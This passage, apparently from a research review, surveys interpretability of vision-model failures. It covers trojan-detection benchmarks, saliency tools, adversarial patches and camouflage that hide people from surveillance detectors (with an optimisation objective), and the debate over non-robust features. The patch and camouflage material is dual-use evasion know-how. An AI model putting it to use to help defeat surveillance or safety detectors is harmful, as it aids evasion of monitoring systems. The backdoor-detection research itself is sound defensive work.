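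Even these scores may be inflated, because people can choose the right option just because it looks a little less wrong than the others, as in the experiments with fooling images. The team suspected this happened with one method whose pictures looked essentially like noise.

When the team also added the benchmark's four actual trigger patches to the image collection, SNAFUE included the right one in its final ten images in only two of the four cases. In other tests, its final images shared too many features to show which one caused the error. One set, which made a network confuse two breeds of dog, had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common.

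Many researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most to a model's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency tools on images that already contained a trigger patch, an easier task than the other methods had, and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the answer changes, beat it consistently. These results are a reason to be cautious about explanations that rest on such maps, including the earlier one of why a doodle made a model label a crab as an ant.

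### Are implanted flaws easier to find?

Implanted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, for several reasons. Training on a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between it and the wrong answer. The triggers were also objects that most people would recognise, whereas a natural flaw may involve a combination of shape, colour and background that has no name. An engineer looking for a natural flaw also doesn't have a list of eight options to choose from.

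In one respect, though, the benchmark is harder than real debugging. An engineer would be glad to find any serious flaw, but a method gets credit on the benchmark only for finding the implanted trigger.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that removed the list of options. The network contained four more trojans with secret natural triggers, which entrants could use any method to guess. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, while the one that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. One of the two successful entries, a modified version of feature-level patches, also set a new record on the original benchmark.

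This is encouraging, because guessing "carrot" without a list is much harder than picking it from eight options. But both successful entries compared the altered network with a normal one, which helped them separate the implanted flaw from everything else the network had learned. An engineer whose model picked up a flaw during ordinary training has no clean copy to compare it with. Another entry that did not rely on this comparison tended to produce the normal features of the target class instead of the trigger. Style triggers remained hard to find.

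### Newer tests

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the prediction step as well, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their system uses a language model to propose what a vision model relies on and to design experiments with generated and edited images. It then tests its description by generating pictures that should score high and others that should score low. If the scores don't separate clearly enough, it revises the description and tries again, for up to ten rounds. For one model that recognised teddy bears, the system's first description was "educational settings", but the test pictures suggested that the model relied on a child interacting with the bear.

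The team tested the system on 130 models with 18 types of known flaws, such as a bird detector that works best on beaches. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from three methods that didn't revise their first answer. It was worse at finding several causes at once. Among ten extra models that each relied on two attributes, it found both in 80% of cases when the model needed both together, but in only 20% when either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one.

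These flaws are even tidier than trojans. The team combined an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when the attribute is missing, instead of training the flaws into a network. The system also produced plausible findings about real models. According to its tests, the detector YOLOv8 relies partly on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. However, two generated pictures of a pedestrian, one with a crosswalk and one without, may also differ in lighting, distance and pose. Removing only the crosswalk from a real photograph would be a cleaner test. The system also looks for what a model relies on in ordinary pictures, so it doesn't test whether a particular patch fools a model because of the part that people can name.

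Researchers can also test a cause by removing it from the network instead of the image. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) did this for backdoors, also called trojans. It used knowledge of each trigger to find a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the trigger, then used that direction to remove the backdoor. This is direct evidence that the direction matters, but the method requires already knowing the trigger.

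## Patterns in patches and camouflage that fool object detectors

An attack fools a classifier by causing a wrong label. To hide a person from an object detector, an attack has to lower the confidence of every box that would report the person, but it doesn't have to make the detector report something else instead. This makes it harder to predict what a meaningful pattern would look like, because the absence of a person has no characteristic appearance.

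### How a patch hides a person

Many person-hiding patches follow the approach of Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built on it too. In outline, a program pastes the patch onto photographs of people, runs the detector, and changes the patch's pixels to reduce

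$$L_{\text{obj}}=\max(p_1,p_2,\ldots,p_n)$$

Here $p_i$ is the detector's confidence that candidate $i$ contains an object, and $n$ is the number of candidates. The program lowers the highest confidence until another candidate's is higher, then lowers that one, so over many steps they all fall. As in the search for feature-level patches, the program also varies the view at random and penalises abrupt colour changes, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, the patches of Thys and colleagues hid people from a YOLO detector when printed on paper.

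How often a patch succeeds depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, printed a pattern on clothes and photographed the wearers from a raised camera, as a surveillance system would. YOLOv5's mean confidence that a person was present fell from 84.30% to 39.38%, and its confidence was below the 50% threshold in 392 of 525 images. With a lower threshold, YOLOv5 would have detected some of these people but also made more false detections.

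Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. In simulated street scenes, the detector missed 5.6% of people without a pattern on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. When people wore patterned clothes, it missed 29% to 46% by day and 54% to 79% at night, depending on which detector the pattern was made for. In the team's videos, YOLOv5 detected people in patterned clothes 9% of the time when they stood still and 36% when they walked, perhaps because moving limbs fold the cloth and expose parts of the body. It detected people in plain clothes every time, whether they stood or walked.

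To compare patches fairly at different distances, Bagley and colleagues displayed them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which let them swap patches without moving anything. The effect tended to weaken as the distance grew from two to nine metres, but it varied with large, erratic jumps. From further away, neighbouring colours blend in the camera and fine patterns disappear.

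### Attraction and suppression

There are two main accounts of what these patterns do inside a detector. One, which can be called attraction, is that the detector responds so strongly to the patch that its response concentrates there instead of on the person. The other is suppression, in which the pattern weakens the detector's response to features that identify a person, such as the head, torso and limbs.

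The best evidence for attraction comes from patches that don't touch the objects they hide, and so can't work by covering the objects or breaking up their outlines. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes a patch that can sit anywhere in the image and make the detector miss every object in it. Patches of this kind lowered YOLO's AP, averaged over all classes, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

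Huang and colleagues argue that their pattern works by suppression, unlike AdvReal, an earlier clothing pattern from the same group. In heat maps of the areas that most influenced the detector, the response concentrated on the AdvReal pattern, but with the new pattern it was spread out and no longer followed the shape of the body. That would mean both accounts are right, for different patterns. However, the team shows only six examples, and heat maps of this general kind did poorly on the trojan benchmark described earlier.

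Their other evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks:

- The new pattern's success rate on YOLOv2 was 89.71% whether a detection had to overlap the person's true position by 10% or by 50%. The team infers that the pattern weakens person features and doesn't merely shift the boxes. But AdvReal's rate was just as steady, at 53.9% and 54.1%, so this measure can't separate the two accounts.
- When the team cut up both patterns and stitched them back together, AdvReal stopped working and the new pattern didn't. However, they had optimised the new pattern with the stitching included, so it had an obvious advantage.
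- The detector's average internal response was 12% weaker with the new pattern than with AdvReal. Without a figure for ordinary clothes, this could equally mean that AdvReal strengthened the response.

The controls are more convincing. White, grey and random-noise patterns of the same area hid people from YOLOv2 in only 13% to 17% of the images. Covering a person is clearly not enough, and most of the effect comes from the optimisation. (The results on transfer are harder to interpret. In one comparison, the pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN 79% of the time, but in another, patterns made for YOLO detectors managed at most 30%.)

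Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) tested suppression more directly in *Out-of-the-box*, although they used small pixel changes instead of patches. For each detected object, they looked for a minimal set of pixels that was enough for the detector to still report the object when the rest of the image was masked. Then they disturbed only those pixels. If suppression can hide an object, damaging these pixels should remove the detection, even though the attack adds nothing designed to attract a response.

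A single crude change, such as blurring, removed 7.8% of YOLO's detections when it affected the part of the set inside the object's box, and 3.3% when it affected the part outside. For RT-DETR, a detector with a different design, neither figure was above 0.1%. Changes found by a more careful search removed about 28% to 33% of YOLO's detections under a limit on how visible they could be. Under the same limit, noise along the edges of the box removed 10%, and noise over the whole image removed 0.3%.

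Most detections survived even the careful search. The team suspects that many images contain several sufficient sets, so the detector can rely on another when an attack damages one. If so, a pattern that covers most of the body should be more likely to fool the detector than a small patch.

The study also weakens the case for attraction. In 62.45% of cases, some or all of the sufficient pixels lay outside the box, which suggests that detectors rely on an object's surroundings. A patch placed away from an object might therefore hide it by disturbing those surroundings. This is only suggestive, because a detector may use different evidence in an intact photograph than in a mostly masked one. The same kind of search, under the same limit, also created a false detection in about half of the images. A change that weakens the evidence for one object can evidently add evidence for another, so attraction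 and suppression may often occur together.

An experiment could distinguish attraction from suppression by showing the detector the pattern both on an empty background and on a person. If the pattern works by attraction, the detector should respond strongly to it in both cases. If it works by suppression, the detector should respond weakly to the pattern alone, and should respond less to the person's uncovered head and legs than it would with an unoptimised pattern.

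### Eyes and repeated tiles

Certain shapes recur in these attacks. In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) tested six drone detectors against patches from earlier work. The three most effective patches all had concentric rings around a centre, like an eye. To find out whether the eyes mattered, Quaranta drew a new patch by hand with three eyes, without optimising it to fool a detector, as in a copy/paste test.

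The hand-drawn eyes lowered AP by up to 19 points, but the best of the published patches lowered it more on five of the six detectors. On the three detectors trained on real photographs, a plain white patch lowered AP by 10, 7 and 3 points, while the eyes lowered it by 4 and 9 points on the first two and made no real difference on the third. The eyes therefore seem to add little to the effect of covering part of the drone.

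Quaranta also covered whole drones with repeated copies of a patch, shaded to follow the surface. The table shows how many percentage points recall (the share of drones that the detector finds) fell.

| Pattern on the drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, optimised for YOLOv5 | 57 | 1 | 7 |
| The same patch as repeated tiles | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Repeated tiles, optimised for YOLOv10 | 39 | 31 | 34 |
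| One white patch | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| White tiles | 27 | 25 | 9 |
| Random-noise tiles | 34 | 23 | 17 |

Tiles of the repeated patch damaged all three detectors, while the single patch badly damaged only the one it was made for. Most of the damage from tiling also occurred with the white and random control tiles, so it is weak evidence that the optimised pattern transfers between detectors. On YOLOv5, random tiles did slightly more damage than tiles optimised for that detector. White tiles in effect paint the drone white, which may make it harder to tell from a bright sky. Optimisation made the clearest difference on YOLOv10, where the optimised tiles lowered recall by 25 and 34 points and the controls by 9 and 17.

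### Colour clusters and camouflage

Since distance blurs fine patterns, Bagley and colleagues merged neighbouring pixels into clusters of a single colour while optimising the patch. The better of their two clustered patches lowered YOLOv2's AP to 16.3, compared with 25.0 for a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method. Merging the pixels only after optimisation still lowered AP to 30.6, so most of the effect doesn't seem to need fine detail. However, patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters worked poorly.

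*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts the pattern much further. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points, so that each cell contains everything closer to its own point than to any other. The program can only move the points, and the colours come from a fixed palette. The resulting pattern looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage on some military clothing.

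A pattern with the same colours and number of cells, but with the points in random positions, is therefore an unusually good control. Both versions break up the outline of the body, so if that were what hid people, the random version should work about as well.

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) made a different kind of comparison, using vehicles in a simulated city. They first designed a pattern that matched the surroundings as closely as possible, ignoring how any vision model would respond. This pattern shows what ordinary camouflage can do by itself. They then adjusted it to shift a vision model's response away from the vehicle, while keeping it natural-looking.

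The table gives AP, in per cent, for the three studies. The studies calculate AP differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The starting value for Bagley and colleagues is 100 because they treated each detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer.

| Pattern and detector | No pattern | Unoptimised control | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered patch, YOLOv2 | 100 | 92.2 (random pixels) | 16.3 |
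| The same patch, DETR | 100 | 77.7 (random pixels) | 50.6 |
| The same patch, YOLOv5x | 100 | 88.4 (random pixels) | 77.8 |
| Voronoi patch, YOLOv10 | – | 45 (random cells) | 39 to 42 |
| Voronoi clothing, YOLOv10 | – | 59 to 70 (random cells) | 26 to 29 |
| Vehicle pattern, Faster R-CNN | 47.9 | 24.7 (matches background) | 13.7 |
| Vehicle pattern, Co-DETR | 59.6 | 54.0 (matches background) | 27.7 |

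Random pixels had little effect on YOLOv2, the detector the clustered patch was made for, but they caused about half of the total loss on DETR and YOLOv5x, which were not used to make it. Reporting only the first and last columns would therefore make the patch look about twice as transferable as it is. Bagley and colleagues also tested physical versions of their patches against detectors other than YOLOv2, but found the results too poor to report.

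For the Voronoi clothing, the gap between random and optimised cells was 32 to 43 points, depending on the palette, so broken outlines alone clearly don't explain the effect. It persisted when the background changed and carried over to other YOLO detectors, with an average loss of 37 points. But when the researchers kept the arrangement of the cells and swapped in a different palette, the patterns did no better than random ones. The detector apparently responds to particular colours in a particular arrangement. A description such as "angular patches in woodland colours" fits the random version equally well, so it doesn't capture what causes the error.

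Clothing covers more of the body than a patch, but this only partly explains why the Voronoi pattern did so little as a patch. Patterns optimised as patches lowered AP by only 6 to 8 points when used as clothing. The clothing patterns had also been optimised on a larger set of images, which may have helped. All these tests were digital, and the clothed people were computer-generated.

In the vehicle results, ordinary camouflage accounted for 68% of the total loss on Faster R-CNN but only 18% on Co-DETR. The patterns were less successful in a physical trial, in which Xie and colleagues printed them, stuck them to a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 scored 0.84 with the optimised pattern and 0.74 with no pattern, so the camouflage made the truck easier for it to detect. The score of another detector, GroundingDINO, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

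### Patches that look like dogs

Most optimised patches look odd enough to attract attention on a person's chest. Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this with a pretrained image generator, a GAN. Their method searches the generator's natural-looking pictures of a chosen category, such as dogs, for one that hides people from a detector. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model and also lets the category change. Its search starts with a picture of a dog and alternates between altering the category and altering the picture's details.

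When 45 people each chose the four most natural-looking patches from a collection, 34 picked the best *Diff-NAT* patch. Participants only compared the patches with one another and didn't have to say what any patch showed. How natural a pattern looks also depends on where it appears. When volunteers rated the naturalness of patterns on vehicles, Hu and colleagues' pattern averaged 3.5 and Xie and colleagues' camouflage averaged 6.0.

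If a patch that looks like a dog hides its wearer from a detector, the effect could come from the dog or from finer details in the image. To test how much the subject matters, Yan and colleagues kept it fixed and optimised only the details, then measured YOLOv3's average precision (AP) for people. Lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Subject of the patch | Width in pixels | AP |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 512 | 24.2 |
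| An astronaut riding a horse | 512 | 25.4 |
| A cat stretching on a windowsill | 512 | 53.9 |
| A field of sunflowers | 512 | 60.1 |
| A dog | 256 | 56.5 |

The dog and the astronaut worked about equally well despite having little in common, whereas the cat was far less effective. This is hard to explain by simple attraction, in which the detector reports the animal and misses the person. YOLOv3 has classes for both cats and dogs, so the cat should have worked as well as the dog. The smaller dog did about as badly as the cat, which the team attributes to the diffusion model working better and allowing finer control over details at the larger size. However, they report only one figure for each subject, so some of these differences may come from a lucky or unlucky starting point.

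The subject of the picture may still matter. At the smaller size, the team also tried the reverse, varying the category while keeping the starting noise fixed, and AP fell to 33.0. But the search represents the category as a list of numbers, which can drift to values that don't correspond to any word, so this result doesn't mean that any particular kind of animal is especially good at hiding people.

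Poor transfer between detectors is another reason to doubt that a patch hides people because it looks like a dog. A patch that Hu and colleagues' method produced for one small detector, YOLOv3-tiny, lowered that detector's average precision (AP) to 10.0, but YOLOv4's AP with the same patch was 65.1. In the simulated scenes of Huang and colleagues, a patch from the same method hid people from YOLOv2 69% of the time, while the newer YOLOv8 still detected 98% of them. The picture on a patch is the same for every detector, so its subject can't be sufficient to hide someone from detectors in general.

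None of these studies includes the control that would settle the question, which has to vary the dog and the optimised detail separately. It would need at least four kinds of patch, all of the same size and in the same position:

1. Ordinary pictures of dogs from the same generator, with no optimisation.
2. Ordinary pictures of other subjects, with similar colours and contrast.
3. Optimised dogs, from many different starting points.
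4. The same optimised dogs cut into small squares and shuffled, so that the local detail remains but the dog is gone.

People who don't know the test's purpose should name what they see in each patch, to confirm that the dogs are recognisable and the shuffled versions are not. If the dog alone matters, ordinary pictures of dogs should hide people better than ordinary pictures of other things. If the local detail is enough, the shuffled patches should keep most of their effect. If the effect requires both, neither the ordinary dog pictures nor the shuffled patches should work.

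In that case, it would help to add a fifth patch, painted by an artist who copies an optimised dog by eye, like the freehand copies of adversarial doodles. The copy would keep the visible pose, markings and colours but lose most of the detail that came only from the optimisation.

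## Explanations from the training data

Besides ears and tails, photographs of dogs may share faint patterns that people don't notice. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can learn to use these patterns if they help to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks often work by changing such patterns. If so, a perturbation that looks like static can contain real information about the class it makes the classifier predict.

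### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that remains true under the worst perturbation within the budget:

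$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using only two measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint pattern in the fur averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, ear shape has a usefulness of 0.71. The fur pattern has a higher usefulness, 0.89, because it varies little within each class. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.3, ear shape's usefulness falls to 0.49 and the fur pattern's falls to −0.45, which means the pattern points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the classifier will rely heavily on the fur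 pattern.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
3. Relabel the image as the wrong class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label "deer".
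4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ norm of each perturbation was at most 0.5, which is about two brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. The team chose the wrong classes at random or by a fixed rule. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

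| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked and relabelled, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked and relabelled, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Suppose the rule relabels every cat as "deer" and every bird as "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would call clean cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. To recognise a clean cat, it must have learned something about cats from pictures of birds. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so 43.7% is strong evidence that the perturbations contain information about the classes they target.

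The team also trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This fits the explanation that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features, although five designs are a small sample.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test and criticise the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and found the same effect. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the result means.

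### What the new classifier learned from

With random labels, the new classifier might have learned from ordinary, visible features after all. In the cat-and-dog example, the images labelled "cat" would be an even mix of cats and dogs, so their ear measurements would average 0. If each attack shifts the ear measurement by 0.1 towards the new label, the average becomes +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". The shift is too small to notice in a single image, but a classifier can learn from it over thousands. With a fixed rule, the classifier can't learn from the shift in this way, because every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the average is still −0.9 after the shift.

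Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten features from a robust model. The classifier scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-label images, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule images. The total to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3%; Goh uses 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet. A deeper network could probably extract more from the same nudges, so 23.5% is a minimum. The fixed-rule result is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

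*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images and labels scored 49.7% on the clean test set. In another experiment, a handwritten-digit classifier assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels then classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

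Wallace concludes that a new network trained on the first network's wrong answers learns what the first network has learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* but say that it supports their view, since the new network could not do well on clean images unless the features it picked up were useful. They give the example of a half-trained network that calls a horse on a green background a "frog", from which a new network learns that green suggests frogs. The exchange supports the claim that the transferred features are useful, but it does not show that they mean nothing to people, because people can see a green background.

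### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that seem to contain no useful features. The method changes an image so that one network $f$ gives the target label $t$, while ten other networks $f_i$ still give the correct label $y$. It does this by minimising

$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

Any change that makes networks in general more likely to classify the image as the target raises the second term, so the search favours weaknesses specific to $f$. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with these attacks and with ordinary PGD. The last two columns show how often the new network gave a clean photograph its true label, and how often it gave the label that the rule had assigned to that class ("deer" for a cat).

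| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools another network | True label | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fool the original network almost every time, but they rarely transfer to other networks. A new network trained on the attacked images learns from the visible animals instead of the perturbations. This result also contradicts the idea that any set of consistent wrong labels is enough to copy a network.

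The results in the PGD rows are more mixed than the debate suggests. Engstrom and colleagues reply that networks trained on fixed-rule images learn the labels of the perturbations better than the labels of the visible objects. In Nakkiran's replication, this held with the $\ell_2$ budget but not with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the visible animals had more influence.

Nakkiran also constructed a task without non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass, the network was robust. Memorising wrong labels can therefore make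 a network vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would leave the useful but fragile features in place. Stevinson and colleagues likewise present superposition as an additional cause, not a replacement for explanations based on data.

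Another objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) mixes a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to change. The mixture predicts the label, and a small change can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though everything useful in it is robust. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the fixed-rule experiment excludes such mixtures, because the attack would change only the useless part, so the new classifier would link the useful part with the wrong label. This is a good reply for the experiment, but the definition still doesn't distinguish these mixtures from features whose useful part is itself non-robust.

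Goh's other construction is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It adds up many weak, fragile features that together predict the label well. Such a sum could be spread over the whole image, with no single part that a person could point to.

### Other kinds of learning

A feature that helps a classifier may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using another kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues' work. Each image in it starts as an unrelated image or noise and is changed until a chosen network's next-to-last layer responds as it would to, say, a photograph of a dog. The result looks like a dog if the network was adversarially trained, but more like the starting image or noise if it is an ordinary network.

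Li and colleagues trained networks on robust and non-robust images in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and had the network match altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), fill in hidden parts of an image, or remove added noise, as diffusion models do. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached when the network was trained on ordinary photographs. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the robust images preserved 79% of that accuracy and the non-robust images only 31%. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

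They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning, which may be too strong. In the non-robust images, the visible content has nothing to do with the label. A network that learns without labels mostly learns the visible content, because it needs that to fill in gaps or remove noise, so it could easily miss a faint pattern that does predict the label. The study also didn't use the relabelled images, so it suggests the features are less general but doesn't overturn the main experiment.

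### Whether people could have seen the features

Menn and colleagues offer a different, partial explanation of the relabelling result. If a perturbation towards "cat" contains cat features that people could recognise, the image's new label is partly correct, so it is not surprising that a classifier can learn from it.

Goh's 23.5% accuracy gives this explanation some support, because it came from robust features, which are often recognisable. But Menn and colleagues did not run the relabelling experiment. The explanation also depends on targeted attacks, for which they found weaker evidence of recognisable features.

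The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't depend on whether people can recognise it. Faint tiger stripes on a cat, for example, could be obvious once amplified but still non-robust, because a tiny change could erase or reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations contain useful, fragile features. They also claimed that people can't understand these features, but supported this mainly by the fact that the altered images still look like the originals.

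*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns that have no meaning of their own but are usually entangled with larger patterns that people can recognise. An attack could then change the small patterns and leave the larger ones almost intact.

To test Menn and colleagues' explanation directly, researchers could average the perturbations from the fixed-rule dataset over many models, as in the earlier experiment, and ask people to name the target class. They could then train one classifier on the averaged part and another on the remainder. If only the first learned the true classes, the explanation would be much better supported.

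### Why robust models have recognisable gradients

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plotted the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly each pixel affects it. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features much more closely than those of ordinary networks. Attacks on the robust networks also tended to produce visible features of another class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used only the gradients of one robust classifier to draw new pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurred images. The method repeatedly changed an image in small steps that raised a class score.

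The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cautions that claims about robust models and human vision rest mostly on such visualisations. Later experiments by Gaziv and colleagues gave these claims stronger support by showing that perturbations from robust networks changed what people reported seeing.

The cat-and-dog example helps to show why robust training has this effect. The best ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives ear shape a weight of 1 and the fur pattern a weight of 20. For a linear classifier the weights are the gradient, so a picture of the gradient would show almost nothing but the fur. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for simple data of this kind and small budgets, robust training in effect replaces each variance $v$ with a larger one:

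$$v_{\text{robust}}=\frac{v}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda}+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. The added amount matters little for ear shape, which already varies a lot, but it greatly reduces the weight of the fur pattern. The pattern's weight is only 1.7 times that of ear shape at $\lambda=10$, and about half that of ear shape at $\lambda=1$. The gradient therefore turns towards ear shape, the difference people would notice.

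Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training has the same effect as their averaging. It tends to shrink the gradient, and because noise makes the gradient larger without improving accuracy, training removes the noise. It also spreads the gradient more evenly. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, weights of 1.8 and 0.2 give the same score as two weights of 1, but their squares add up to 3.28 instead of 2, so training favours the even weights. These fill in parts of the object that the uneven weights would nearly leave out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

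*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) gives a more general account. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible images, and most small pixel changes lead away from that part. If a model responds less to those changes than to realistic ones, such as a longer ear, its gradient must point mostly along realistic changes. Srinivas and Bordt measured how closely models' gradients matched those of generative models, and found that the match correlated well with this selective robustness. The robustness appeared after adversarial training and also in models trained with a penalty on large gradients or with random noise. The match was best at moderate robustness. When a model became too robust, it also stopped responding to realistic changes, and both its accuracy and the match fell.

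A recognisable gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a robust model. People looking at a picture of a gradient mostly notice its largest values, but an attack can use all of them. Suppose that 100 pixel values have a gradient of 1 and form a clear outline, and that another 3,000 have a gradient of 0.1 and look plain grey. An attack that shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ changes the score by about $100\varepsilon$ through the outline and $300\varepsilon$ through the grey, so about three quarters of the effect comes from the grey area.

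Training on recognisable images does not guarantee a robust classifier either. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on their robust images produced a fairly robust classifier. But when Li and colleagues tested such a classifier with AutoAttack, a set of strong standard attacks, its accuracy was only 12.4% at a budget of 4/255.

### Texture and local shape

Explanations based on texture are more specific about which visible properties a model relies on. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. A ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, whereas people mostly go by shape in such pictures. The same architecture relied more on shape after training on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the preference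 for texture was not built into its design. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a weaker preference for texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" in the mixed pictures included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage over shape. People answered by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

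They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed them to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 classes. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy the people and networks kept.

| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
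|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape disrupted (3 by 3) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape disrupted (6 by 6) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
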